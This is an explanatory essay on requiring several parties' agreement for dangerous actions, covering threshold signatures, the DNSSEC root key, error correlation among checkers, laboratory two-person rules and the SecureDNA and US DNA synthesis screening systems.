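Someone, whom cryptographers call the *dealer*, had to choose the 11 and the 4 and hand out the shares. The dealer has seen the whole key and can sign any order alone. Since the gate receives only one ordinary signature, the keyholders might never find out. The dealer is therefore a hidden sovereign at the gate. If one government dealt the shares for an international agreement, every other government would have to trust it not to sign orders alone.

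Connolly and colleagues write that the keyholders must trust a dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them afterwards. The keyholders can check some of the dealer's work. For instance, verifiable secret sharing lets them confirm that their shares all belong to the same polynomial, so a dealer can't give some of them useless shares. But they can't confirm that the dealer has deleted every copy of the secret values.

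In a 1990 conference paper, *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons called all existing shared secret schemes "autocratic" because every participant had to trust one person or device unconditionally. The problem persists. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) note that SecureDNA's foundation generates the key that its servers share. They call the foundation the system's "singular root of trust", the party on which every other check ultimately depends.

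### Making a key that nobody has seen

Keyholders can avoid having a dealer if each of them deals part of the key. Ingemarsson and Simmons proposed a protocol without a trusted party, and the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a widely used approach in 1991. In a 2-of-3 scheme it works roughly like this:

1. Each keyholder secretly chooses a random line.
2. Each calculates the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, keeps one and sends the others privately to the other two keyholders.
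3. Each adds up the three values they now have, and the total is their share of the key.
4. Each publishes a disguised version of their line's starting number. Anyone can combine these into the group's public key, but nobody can work backwards to the private key.

The table shows one possible result, again modulo 17.

| Chosen by | Secret line | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
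| A | 3 + 9x | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 12 + 5x | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 13 + 7x | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 11 + 4x | 15 | 2 | 6 |

The totals are the shares from the earlier example. The private key is again 11, because 3 + 12 + 13 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17, but this time nobody has seen it. A knows the 3 and would need another keyholder's help to find the rest, as a 2-of-3 rule requires. The keyholders also publish commitments to their lines, so anyone who receives a false value can detect it.

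This replaces trust in a dealer with other assumptions. *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes* describes a related method that requires secure channels between the participants. To set those up, the participants must know who is at the other end. If one party secretly posed as both B and C, it would have two shares and could sign alone. The mathematics also can't determine who should be in the group. FROST assumes that someone has already chosen the signers, so someone must still do the first of the sovereign's four jobs.

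### Making stolen shares useless

A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. Shamir noticed that keyholders can easily guard against this by moving to a new line that also starts at the secret, 11. A share from the old line can't be combined with one from the new line to recover the secret.

They can do this without a dealer by repeating the procedure in the table with lines that start at zero. Suppose these lines add up to 5x. A, B and C add 5, 10 and 15 to their old shares, which become 3, 12 and 4 after wrapping around. A and B can still recover the secret, since 2 × 3 − 12 = −6, which wraps around to 11. But a thief with A's old share and B's new one would calculate 2 × 15 − 12 = 18, which wraps around to 1 instead of 11.

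Refreshing the shares protects the key only if a thief gets too few from any one period to reconstruct it. Someone who steals two shares between refreshes can reconstruct the key, and later refreshes won't stop them from using it.

Replacing keyholders without changing the key is safe only if the departing keyholders destroy their old shares. Shamir counted a departing executive's share as deleted only if even the executive could no longer access it, and nobody can verify that from outside. If a 3-of-5 group replaces three members over the years, and all three kept shares from the same period, they can still sign together. The only complete fix is a new key, and every gate must then be updated to accept it.

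### The internet's root key

The internet has relied on a multinational group of keyholders since 2010. The domain name system turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers check whether an address is genuine. Each signature depends on a key higher up, in a chain that ends at a single root key. Someone who misused that key could help direct people to fake websites.

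Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the functions known as IANA, operates the root key under a contract from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the rules. The private key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites in the United States. Each site has seven "crypto officers", and three of them must take part before anyone can use the key. Seven other people hold shares of a key that protects the backups. Five shares are needed to recover that key, and the holders must prove once a year that they still have theirs.

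These 21 keyholders come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Tanzania and Sri Lanka, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Only three are from the United States.

The officers usually meet four times a year. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each brings the key to a safe-deposit box holding a credential for the signing device. In a typical ceremony, they use the root key to sign the working keys that will protect the top of the address book for the next three months. They also act as witnesses and report back to the internet community. One officer's account, published by LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, describes a routine ceremony in April 2025 with four officers, one more than the minimum.

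At either site, five officers would have to stay away to prevent a ceremony. The operator also has emergency procedures for when too few keyholders are available. Since April 2020, the rules have let it prepare signatures further ahead in a disaster and keep them in reserve. American presidents similarly gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Both systems can keep working when people are out of reach, but only because those people agreed before they knew the circumstances.

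ICANN appoints the keyholders, according to the trade site NicNames. It chooses from volunteers and excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, which also helps manage the root. The operator keeps the list of keyholders and runs the sites that store the devices and credentials, and its policy committee must approve any change to the rules. Outside keyholders make secret misuse much harder, but ICANN and its contractor still do most of what a sovereign would do.

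A sovereign was also involved in the background. *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010) describes managing the keys under requirements from the US Department of Commerce. An earlier US government diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, showed an alternative in which several organizations would each hold a share of the root key, which would have come closer to doing without a central operator.

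ICANN can't force the people who run the computers that look up addresses to accept its key, though, so replacing the key is slow. The operator generated a new key in April 2024, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, but did not start signing with it until October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's report that the change went as planned, although it affected some systems. The old key is due for revocation in January 2027. Anyone who built one public key into thousands of DNA synthesizers would have a similar problem replacing it, and some owners might not want the update.

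### An election lost with one key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because one person lost a key.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) uses Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to contribute before anyone could see the result. IACR (2025) explained that this was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or determine the outcome. heise online's *WTF* reports that each trustee generated their own keys and that the election was for seven posts.

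After a month of voting, two trustees supplied their parts. The third had irretrievably lost his key, which IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association declared the election void and held another from November 21 to December 20. It replaced the trustee and changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. The second election apparently worked, since IACR now lists a president whose term began in 2026.

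Under the new rule, one trustee can lose a key without harm, but two can collude to read the votes. A dealer who had kept a copy of the key could have rescued the first election, and could also have read every ballot. (Someone chose these keyholders as well: minutes of the IACR (2025) board mention the president setting up that year's election committee, whose members were the trustees.)

The cryptographers could simply vote again. But when a gate protects equipment needed to make a vaccine, people could die if a key is lost and no one can override the gate. Whoever can override it is effectively another keyholder, who can open the gate alone.

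### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone used enough keys to sign a particular message, but not that the keyholders understood it or even used the keys themselves. A biosafety officer could sign a DNA sequence thousands of letters long without knowing what it does. In February 2025, keyholders at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a huge theft that looked like a routine transfer. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, but the right checks depend on the application, so FROST can't supply them.

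The message may also be genuine but wrong. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how, one night in 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, decided that it was probably a false alarm because it would make no sense to launch only five. A signature on the report would have shown which system sent it, but not whether any missiles had been launched.

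A signature also cannot guarantee that a machine will enforce it, because someone who controls the physical gate may be able to replace the public key or remove the lock. Rival states faced this problem when they planned sealed sensors to detect underground nuclear tests, because they had no third party that both sides trusted. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a design in which each sensor would create its own signing key after both sides had sealed it, so that neither could blame a forged message on a defector who had known the key.

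The builder could still have hidden something inside the sensors. One proposal was for the builder to make several and let the other side choose some to take apart. If the builder had rigged one sensor out of ten and the other side dismantled nine at random, the rigged one would have a one-in-ten chance of being buried. Engineers could take similar precautions with the lock on a DNA synthesizer, but a synthesizer without a working lock would make the same DNA without anyone's signature.

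## How much safety does each extra keyholder add?

Cryptography can block an action until three of five keyholders use their keys, but it can't ensure that they judge the request correctly. How much safety extra keyholders add depends on how often each one errs and, even more, on whether they err on the same requests.

### When anyone can act alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which cools the whole planet. The unilateralist's curse is that when many actors can each do something alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

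Suppose N actors could each take a harmful action, and each has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it a good idea and taking it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, that is 41% for five actors and 88% for twenty.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone means well and nobody is biased towards acting. Each actor's estimate of the action's value is just the true value plus some random error. If the action is harmful by about the size of a typical error, each actor has a 16% chance of misjudging it as beneficial, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The paper's real examples include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, something many other people could have done but hadn't.

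Actors who understand the curse can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone, but they need a good idea of how many others are in the same position. A threshold scheme corrects for the curse automatically. If any one of five keyholders can act, the highest of their five estimates of the action's value decides the outcome. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the middle estimate decides it. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the lowest does, and the curse is reversed because the most pessimistic keyholder can block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example, and the dual key in Bosnia had the same weakness.

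### Five keyholders who each err one time in ten

Suppose a request needs approval from three of five keyholders, and each keyholder wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests, independently of the others. There are ten possible trios, so the chance that exactly three keyholders wrongly approve is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the small chances that four or all five do so gives 0.86%. The 3-of-5 rule therefore lets through about one-twelfth as many dangerous requests as a single keyholder would.

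Suppose also that each keyholder approves 90% of legitimate requests. A 3-of-5 rule then passes 99% of them, compared with 90% for a single keyholder. A 5-of-5 rule almost never lets a dangerous request through, but it passes only 59% of legitimate ones. If the rule applied to orders of DNA for vaccine research, it would block about two in five legitimate orders.

| Rule | Dangerous requests approved | The same, with a 2% common cause | Legitimate requests approved |
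|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 41% | 42% | over 99.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.8% | 99% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 2.0% | 92% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 59% |

The third column adds a *common-cause failure*, one fault or attack that makes several keyholders fail together. For instance, all five might rely on the same screening software, which misses a particular kind of hazard. If all five therefore approve 2% of dangerous requests, a 3-of-5 rule lets through that 2% plus 0.86% of the remaining 98%, or 2.8% in total. A 2-of-3 rule without the common cause also lets through 2.8%.

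Adding keyholders barely helps after that. With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, the independent part of the risk falls to 0.09%, but the total is still 2.1%. Halving the common-cause risk to 1% while keeping five keyholders would lower the total to 1.8%.

The 2% is only an illustration. Nuclear engineers can instead use *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), which estimates common-cause failure for the US nuclear regulator from data collected through 2020. There seems to be no comparable record for people or software approving catastrophic actions.

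Having several panels, unlike having one large panel, creates a unilateralist's curse if an applicant needs approval from only one of them. If an applicant could go to any of ten separate 3-of-5 panels, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would approve a dangerous request would be 8%, nearly as high as for a single keyholder.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs for the same task, and the computer goes with the majority answer. The method depends on the programs having different faults. (Interest has revived now that AI can write extra versions cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).)

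For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

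Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 test cases, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

An average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. Two programs chosen at random would both fail on about 13, and three would all fail on about one. A second program cut failures by a factor of about 50, and a third cut them by a further factor of about 12. These are large reductions, but if the programs had failed independently, the second would have cut failures by a factor of about 1,900.

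About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Sharing a university did not explain this, since in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. For example, three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements, and more than one student forgot the same arrangement. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The second program failed only when the first did, so running them side by side would have caught none of those 37 failures.

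Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so people working separately stumble in the same places. This can hurt a panel more than the fixed 2% above. Suppose keyholders still wrongly approve 10% of dangerous requests on average, but the rate is 5% for nine requests in ten and 55% for the tenth, which is unusually deceptive. A 3-of-5 panel then wrongly approves 6.0% overall, and a 5-of-9 panel wrongly approves 6.2%. When most keyholders are likely to get a request wrong, a bigger majority vote gets it wrong more reliably. (AI delegates built on the same model might well share errors in this way.)

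The experiment covered one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters still criticized them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had misdescribed their work.

Better experiments might not answer this question for the most dangerous systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates such systems need. A gate meant to prevent a pandemic also needs a very low failure rate, and it will probably receive too few truly dangerous requests for anyone to measure that rate.

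### Two nurses and one dose

People, unlike programs, sometimes check less carefully because someone else is checking the same data. There is good evidence of this from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient.

The evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors is surprisingly thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking with fewer errors. In 2021 Johanna Westbrook, a patient safety researcher in Australia, and her colleagues published a study of 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. As Westbrook (2026) recounts in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, hospital policy required independent double-checks, in which each nurse checks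 every step separately, for nearly 70% of the doses. The nurses did this about 1% of the time. In 93% of checks they shared information as they went along, and the researchers found no link between double-checking and fewer or less serious errors.

That left open whether independent checks would work if nurses actually did them. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses gave sets of medicines containing planted errors, sometimes with single checks and sometimes with independent double-checks.

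Nurses caught 66% of the errors alone and 78% with an independent double-check. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, they would have caught about 89%, because each would miss about a third of the errors and both would miss only about a ninth. The second nurse therefore provided only about half the expected improvement.

The whole benefit came from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with a double-check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% with a double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. They also seemed to try less hard with a partner: their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, and unlike a shared blind spot, it can make the first checker worse when a second is added.

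Double-checks also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. Westbrook now wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a colleague to check. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Neither errors nor deaths increased among 4,417 children over 40 months. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) describe a British program to test whether safe single checks can replace double ones.

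This is decent evidence against routine double-checking on a busy ward, but weaker evidence against a gate that handles a few very dangerous requests a year, since keyholders could spend days on each one. A gate that handles thousands of routine DNA orders would be much more like the ward.

### Seeing the first answer

Most of the nurses in the 2021 study talked to each other while checking, which can keep the second check from being independent. A nurse who hears "ten milligrams" before looking at the syringe is more likely to see ten milligrams. Rank can have the same effect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work, and that a record of a second check doesn't prove that anyone checked independently.

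Suppose two keyholders must both approve a request, and each would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous requests if working alone. If they judge independently, they both approve 1%. If the second keyholder sees the first one's approval and copies it half the time, judging independently otherwise, the pair wrongly approves 5.5%. If the second always copies the first, the pair wrongly approves 10%, the same as one keyholder alone.

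People can also miss a mistake when they check the right thing. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched nurses double-check medicines in simulated emergencies. The nurses could have caught 29 errors at that point, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the very step that was wrong without noticing the mistake.

Breast cancer screening shows how much a more independent second opinion can add. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who could not see each other's decisions. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women for tests, and 82 of them had cancer. The second reading therefore found 13% more cancers, but it also led to the recall of 530 women who did not have cancer. If clearing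 a woman counts as approval, this is a 2-of-2 rule, with the usual drawback of more wrongful refusals.

British breast cancer screening systems let the second reader look up the first reader's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that readers who can't see that decision recall more women and find more cancers than readers who can. However, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that few studies have tested this kind of blinding.

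A gate could easily hide each keyholder's vote until everyone has voted. That would prevent copying, but the keyholders would also need separate evidence. If all five read the same misleading summary from the applicant, they may make the same mistake even without seeing one another's votes.

### More guards, more insiders

Any mistakes the nurses and radiologists made were unintentional, but guards at a nuclear site have to stop people who are deliberately trying to get past them, and some of those people may be guards themselves. After the September 11 attacks, American officials rushed to deploy more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure.

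His first reason was common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains it with aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each added guard might be working for the attackers. If one guard in a hundred would help them, the chance of having at least one such guard is 5% in a force of five and 39% in a force of fifty, by the same formula as the unilateralist's curse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

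A corrupt keyholder is less dangerous than a corrupt guard, since one key isn't enough to open the gate. But adding keyholders without raising the number of keys required makes a scheme weaker. If each keyholder independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, a 2-of-5 scheme has at least two corrupt keyholders about 0.1% of the time, and a 2-of-50 scheme about 9% of the time. The risk is higher if someone is recruiting keyholders as a group.

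Sagan's second reason was shirking, or social loafing among guards. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force's combined effectiveness quickly approaches 100%. No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth.

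Bunn also thought larger forces had advantages Sagan had left out. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards but might not matter much among twenty. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, or for the three-person rule that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use.

The third reason was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a guard force supported the first two reasons. In the simulation, overcompensation did not make security backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests his reasoning more than it provides evidence about real guards.

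Few experiments have studied malice directly. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second decision-maker on the briber's side of a laboratory bribery game. The second person made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Bribery in a game is very different from mass murder, and the result gives no reason to expect that a second person will reliably stop a first who is willing to act.

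The panel calculations apply only to requests that nobody has designed to fool the keyholders. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight programs failed together on only two random cases in a million, but an attacker who knew one of those cases could use it every time. Likewise, an attacker who finds a request that three of five keyholders will misjudge is certain to get it approved, rather than having a 0.86% chance. If the gate lets people resubmit refused requests with small changes, an attacker can keep trying until they find such a request.

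## Can making a dangerous pathogen be made to need several parties' agreement?

A person who wants a dangerous pathogen can take it from somewhere that already has it or try to make it. A rule requiring several people's agreement could apply in the laboratories that store such organisms, or to the companies and machines that make DNA. American and European scientists debated a two-person rule for laboratories in 2008 and 2009, and mostly opposed it. Controls on DNA have gone further, and in November 2026 the United States adopted a policy that bars some DNA synthesizers from running without outside permission.

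### A second person in the laboratory

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In August 2008 the FBI announced that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins had killed himself the week before, so the case never went to trial. A National Academies panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

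If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who already had all the permissions he needed. Ivins was a respected anthrax expert who helped the FBI analyze the spores early in the investigation. The FBI pointed to the hours he had spent alone in his laboratory at night before the mailings. An obvious response was to stop people from working alone.

The debate centered on Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, which have the strictest containment and handle viruses such as Ebola. The directors of all the major American BSL-4 laboratories met in 2008, and *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) reported their conclusions. The directors said that several people usually work near one another on a normal working day, so a two-person rule would mainly matter in the evenings, at weekends, and when one person's experiment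 ran longer than everyone else's. The laboratory would then have to send someone into containment, or keep someone there, only to watch.

The directors thought this would make the work more dangerous. A colleague who is only waiting adds time pressure, stress and interruptions, which specialists in human error recognize as causes of mistakes. The directors did want two people present for some jobs, such as handling monkeys, climbing ladders and training new staff, but for safety rather than security.

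The directors preferred video monitoring to a second person because they agreed it was cheaper and better for both safety and security. All the laboratories already had remote-controlled cameras that could follow a person around, and their freezers usually recorded who took material out.

European experts broadly agreed with the Americans, but had less confidence in cameras. Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues (2009), in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories*, wanted each laboratory to assess an activity's risks beforehand and decide whether it needed two people. They thought cameras could help prevent unauthorized access and theft, but do little to ensure people handled pathogens properly. Nisii, Castilletti and colleagues (2013), in *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, described scientists on both continents as "strongly opposing" the rule. European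 laboratories relied instead on badges, cameras, background checks and an inventory of every sample.

These articles give opinions rather than experimental results, from people who know the work well and would also have had to put up with the rule. Their safety argument is plausible, especially since double-checking by nurses has produced only modest benefits. But it mostly concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks such as the anthrax letters.

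A camera offers limited protection against a malicious insider because it records a theft without blocking it, though it may deter someone who expects a competent person to watch the recording. A colleague at the next bench can question suspicious behavior immediately, but may notice nothing if absorbed in their own work. Inventories are also less reliable for microbes than for warheads, because someone can grow more microbes from a tiny sample.

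The proposed rule would also not have covered the laboratory at the center of the case. Ivins handled anthrax at Biosafety Level 3, as American scientists normally do, one level below the laboratories the rule applied to. There are far more laboratories at Level 3, so a two-person rule covering them would have cost much more.

In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a compulsory, nuclear-style national personnel reliability program. The board judged that the extra measures would burden research, and that there was too little evidence they would catch a dangerous insider to justify this. A National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion that year and put more emphasis on a culture in which laboratory staff trust one another and report their concerns.

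Since 2012, American regulations have required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards. The regulations contain no general requirement for a second person in the room. The government thus requires insiders to be vetted, as the Air Force does for missile crews, but leaves each of them physically able to act alone.

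### Checking an order without reading it

A *chokepoint* is a step or supply that everyone attempting an action must use, so access can be controlled there. Buying synthetic DNA is close to a chokepoint for someone building a virus from its genetic code. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a 2026 strategy from the Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene because an order reveals both what the customer wants and who the customer is.

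The weakness of this chokepoint became widely known in 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted them properly. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and companies agreed on common checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, partly to stop customers from shopping around for a less careful supplier (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Baum and colleagues put the consortium's share of global DNA synthesis at about 80%.

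SecureDNA is an attempt to automate the check without exposing customers' trade secrets or the list of hazards. A query works like this:

1. Software at the DNA supplier, or inside a benchtop machine, cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a number.
2. The software *blinds* each number, which means disguising it with a random number that only the software knows.
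3. It sends the blinded numbers to several key servers. Each server applies its share of a secret key and sends back a result.
4. The software combines the results and removes the disguise. This leaves a fingerprint of each piece, which nobody could have calculated without the key.
5. The software sends the fingerprints to a database of hazards, which holds fingerprints made with the same key, and the database server looks for matches.

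A small example shows how the servers can process a number they can't see. Suppose the number 5 represents a piece of DNA and the secret key is 3. The fingerprint is 5 to the power of 3, or 125. The software picks a random power, say 2, and blinds the 5 by squaring it, which gives 25. A server with the whole key would cube the 25 and return 15,625. The software then takes the square root to undo the squaring and gets 125, the correct fingerprint.

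The key can also be split among servers. If one server holds 1 and another holds 2, they raise 25 to those powers and return 25 and 625, which the software multiplies to get 15,625. In SecureDNA, secret sharing lets any three of the five servers do the equivalent. A server could easily guess that 25 came from 5, but the numbers SecureDNA uses are enormous and wrap around, so a blinded number could have come from any piece of DNA.

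The servers therefore run the calculation together but do not approve or reject orders. They process an order for a harmless yeast gene the same way as one for a lethal virus.

The threshold keeps customers' orders and the hazard list secret, because an intruder who obtained the key could work out both. The people who decide what goes into the database also decide which orders count as dangerous. Benchtop machines must follow the database's result, but staff at a company that ships DNA to customers treat it as advice and make the decision themselves.

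SecureDNA's developers tested an early version of the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that customers had ordered from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes. All of these were closely related to a listed hazard, so none was a random false alarm. Baum and colleagues estimate that if every supplier in the world used the system, it would turn down fewer than 100 orders a day before exemptions, which is few enough for people to examine each one.

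### One officer and one foundation

A laboratory developing a vaccine for poultry may need DNA from dangerous strains of bird flu. Its scientists choose those strains from a menu and ask the biosafety officer to sign an exemption. A scientist then submits the order with the exemption and a one-time code from their own device. If the code is valid and the exemption covers every match in the order, the order goes ahead. SecureDNA automatically notifies the laboratory's head, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department.

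This resembles a 2-of-2 rule, with the scientist and the officer as keyholders. But the officer can approve a whole category of organisms in advance. After that, any member of the laboratory with the right certificate can order DNA from those organisms, and the others learn of each order only after it has gone through. The officer and the scientist also normally work for the same institution, which may want the research to succeed.

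The officer's authority comes from a chain of certificates that begins with the SecureDNA Foundation. The gate accepts an exemption if every signature in the chain is valid. The foundation also generates the servers' key, creates the certificates that identify machines and servers, and distributes the software.

The foundation is therefore the system's root of trust. If someone gained control of its signing keys, they could certify a false authority, and every later link in the chain would look genuine. The five key servers would not catch this, because only the database checks exemptions. Nothing suggests that the foundation has misused its position, but a system with five key servers, dozens of national authorities and thousands of officers would still depend on one organization in Switzerland.

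Several organizations could share the foundation's signing keys, as keyholders from several countries do in a limited way for the internet's root key. SecureDNA's developers seem to have considered this, since they told Sherman and colleagues that they had avoided the standard certificate format partly because it doesn't support roots that require a minimum number of signers. Changing the root would be inconvenient, though, because the software contains the root certificates and every user would need a new version.

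SecureDNA has also tried to stay independent of governments. Its designers came from the United States, Europe and China, and Baum and colleagues write that they took no government money, to preserve the project's international neutrality. A private foundation can evidently build a screening system that operates across borders, but it can't require anyone to use it.

### A flaw in the introductions

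At a computer security conference in February 2026, Sherman and colleagues presented the first analysis of SecureDNA as a working system rather than as a piece of mathematics. No full description of its procedures existed, so they worked out what it did partly by reading its source code, about 64,000 lines. They then built a formal model of each exchange of messages and used a program to search for every essentially different way the exchange could unfold if an attacker controlled the network.

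The cryptography held up, but the procedure that synthesizers and servers used to prove their identities to each other had a flaw. A synthesizer could verify which server it had reached, but the server could not verify which synthesizer had contacted it. The synthesizer's signed reply left out details of the connection it belonged to, so a corrupt server could forward the reply to an honest server and pose as the synthesizer. A well-known security protocol from 1978 had a similar flaw, which went unnoticed for 17 years.

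An attacker could have used this to get around the limit on how many queries one synthesizer may make. Without that limit, someone could gradually learn what was on the hazard list. The team built a working demonstration but rated the risk as low. An attacker would first have had to corrupt or impersonate a server, and SecureDNA's staff monitor the system for suspicious traffic.

The fix, about five lines of code, makes each side sign a message that includes both parties' identities and the details of their connection. The same program found no remaining way to fool either side, and SecureDNA adopted the change in version 1.1.0. The analysis also found that the database's answers were not cryptographically tied to the questions, so an attacker might have been able to swap answers if a later version had allowed a certain kind of reconnection. Version 1.1.0 has an optional mode that could fix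 this too.

It is reassuring that outsiders found these problems and that SecureDNA fixed the main one quickly. But SecureDNA's staff also said they rely heavily on spotting and responding to misuse, partly with unpublished software. This reliance is more worrying for a system meant to run without a central authority, because somebody has to keep paying the staff and making sure they stay alert. Sherman and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is expensive and hard to sustain for many years.

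### The policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that let suppliers vouch for their own screening. It takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks.

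Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order above a minimum length to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

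The new policy's rule for benchtop synthesizers is the closest American policy comes to a two-person rule for making DNA. The machine must not run a user's job unless a verified screener has authorized it, although NIST can allow limited offline use under conditions it has checked. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but let their owners use them without anyone else's approval.

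The screener will usually be software, which can recognize a sequence from a known pathogen but can't check at the laboratory what the DNA is for. There may also be several verified screeners, and each supplier will presumably choose one. A customer refused by one supplier could then try another that uses a different screener. The duty to report flagged orders should make this riskier, since the first supplier may already have reported the order to the FBI.

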